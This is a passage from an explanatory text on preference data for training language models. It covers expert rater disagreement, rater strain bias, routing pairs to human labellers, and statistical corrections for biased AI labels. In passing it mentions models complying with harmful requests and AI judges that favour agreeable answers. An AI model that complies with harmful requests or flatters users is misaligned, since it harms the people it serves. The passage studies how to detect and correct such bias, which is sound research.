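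Feedback from ordinary conversations has other problems. Liu and colleagues found that users rarely praise an answer, and that some who do are praising the model for complying with a harmful request. The feedback is also hard to extract automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every user turn in a set of full conversations, it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none.

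Experts can also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health prompts. After practising with a shared guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists each rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. Differences between the responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the quality. Disagreement was highest on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and lowest on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

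Interviews showed that much of the disagreement was principled. One psychiatrist gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second gave a 4, the first gave a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither expert's view.

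Some of this disagreement would disappear if the experts compared pairs of responses, because a strict rater and a lenient one can rank them in the same order. But the stricter expert gave 92% of responses the same score for boundaries, so those scores could hardly rank them. The study used three raters and single replies, and Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The study weakens the idea that asking live experts yields one correct answer for a proxy to learn. The reasons the experts gave in interviews are more informative than their scores, and a dataset that stored only the scores would lose those reasons.

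Working conditions may also affect what people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain might start to favour immediate emotional reassurance. If strain raises the chance of choosing a reassuring response by 15 percentage points and affects a fifth of the labels, the overall preference shifts by 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Where raters would otherwise be evenly split, the shift adds 0.12 to the reassuring response's reward under the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 0.1, that more than triples the odds that the trained policy writes it.

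Shared conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to check whether preferences drift during a work session, after distressing prompts, or when many raters' conditions change at once.

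If labelling conditions affect people's judgments, they affected the labels in old datasets too. A developer who collects new labels can at least record the conditions, limit exposure to distressing material and ask people to judge some pairs again after a rest. With a downloaded dataset, it is usually too late to do any of this.

### Sending selected comparisons to people

A developer can reduce the cost of live feedback by asking people to judge only some pairs. Earlier examples include the human checks in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and the Google DeepMind algorithm that chose the most informative comparisons. *Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues, describes a routing system that learns which comparisons to send to people and which to an AI model.

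At Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a system that looks for pairs an AI model has probably mislabelled.

1. A general language model labels every pair, following the developer's instructions.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels. For each pair, software subtracts the score of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern, so the system trusts it. A strongly negative one means that the label contradicts the pattern, so the system reverses it. People label doubtful pairs in the low-scoring region.
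4. The team trains a new reward model on the trusted and human-labelled pairs, and the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% as many human labels. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data, possibly because the original labels contained mistakes.

The method finds labels that break the AI model's usual pattern, so it could miss a bias that is part of the pattern. If the AI model consistently rates agreeable answers higher, the reward model will learn to do so too, and the affected pairs will look trustworthy. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the trusted pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, so a bias that spoiled one trusted label in 50 would show up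 about twice, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Which pairs receive true labels can matter as much as how many do. In a synthetic experiment, Ding and colleagues obtained true labels for a fifth of the comparisons. Choosing the comparisons on which the labelling model was least certain brought little more than half the benefit of their own method, which also uses other models. Selecting by the model's own uncertainty misses the pairs it labels confidently but wrongly.

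In a blind test, thirteen people also ranked the trained policies' responses by how well they suited a described person. The policy trained with a fifth of the true labels had almost the same average rank as the one trained with all of them, though the policy with all the labels came first more often (38% of the time against 27%). The raters judged for invented people, so the test doesn't show whether real users would be satisfied.

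### Correcting biased labels with a small human sample

People can also label a random sample, which the developer then uses to estimate and subtract the proxy's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple version, called prediction-powered inference, for estimating how often people would prefer one model's answers:

corrected rate = proxy's rate on all pairs − (proxy's rate − people's rate, both on the human-labelled sample)

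Suppose a proxy compares responses from a new policy and an old one on 10,000 pairs and rates the new policy's response higher in 60% of them. On a random sample of 400 further pairs, the proxy also rates the new policy's response higher 60% of the time, but people prefer it only 48% of the time. Subtracting this 12-point gap from the proxy's result on the 10,000 pairs gives a corrected estimate of 48%, so the new policy no longer looks like an improvement.

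The correction removes the bias in the average, but it may not save many human labels. If the proxy and the people disagreed on 24% of the sample, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 using the 400 human labels alone, so the 10,000 proxy labels add almost no precision. If the two disagreed on only 5% of pairs, with mistakes in both directions equally common, the standard error would be 1.2 points. Achieving that using human labels alone would take about 1,700 of them.

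*ABC-Align* (2026) cites a general result that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many machine labels there are. This is a problem for developers training strong policies with weaker proxies, because they have the greatest need to reduce that number.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. They calculate the usual loss on all the AI-labelled pairs. On the pairs that people have also labelled, they calculate the loss with the AI's label and with the human one, and subtract the average difference (AI minus human) from the loss on all the pairs. Training minimises this corrected loss.

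In their main tests, they reversed a random 40% of the labels in each dataset and restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. The table gives each policy's win rate, against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | Ordinary DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
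| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction undid most of the damage from the bad labels, but the errors in the first three rows were random, so those rows are weak evidence about the systematic biases that make proxies risky. The last row is a more realistic test. A small Qwen3 model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one stood in for people, and the two agreed on only 62% of pairs. The correction still helped, though it closed less of the gap. The larger model also judged the results, so no person was involved in that test. Xia and colleagues did not train a policy on the small human-labelled subset alone, so their results don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

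Correction and routing need different samples. Routing picks pairs that the AI model is likely to get wrong, so estimating the model's average bias from those pairs would exaggerate it unless the developer adjusted for how they were chosen. A developer who wants to do both needs to set aside some human labels for randomly chosen pairs.

The model that wrote the responses people judge also matters. If the human-labelled pairs come from a different model than the AI-labelled pairs, Xia and colleagues weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the AI-labelled pairs' model is to write its two responses than the model that wrote them. If it is ten times as likely to write each response, the pair gets a weight of 100, so a handful of old judgements can dominate the correction. When both sets of pairs come from the same model, every weight is 1. A small sample of new human labels on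 a policy's own responses can therefore correct a proxy better than a much larger set of old labels.
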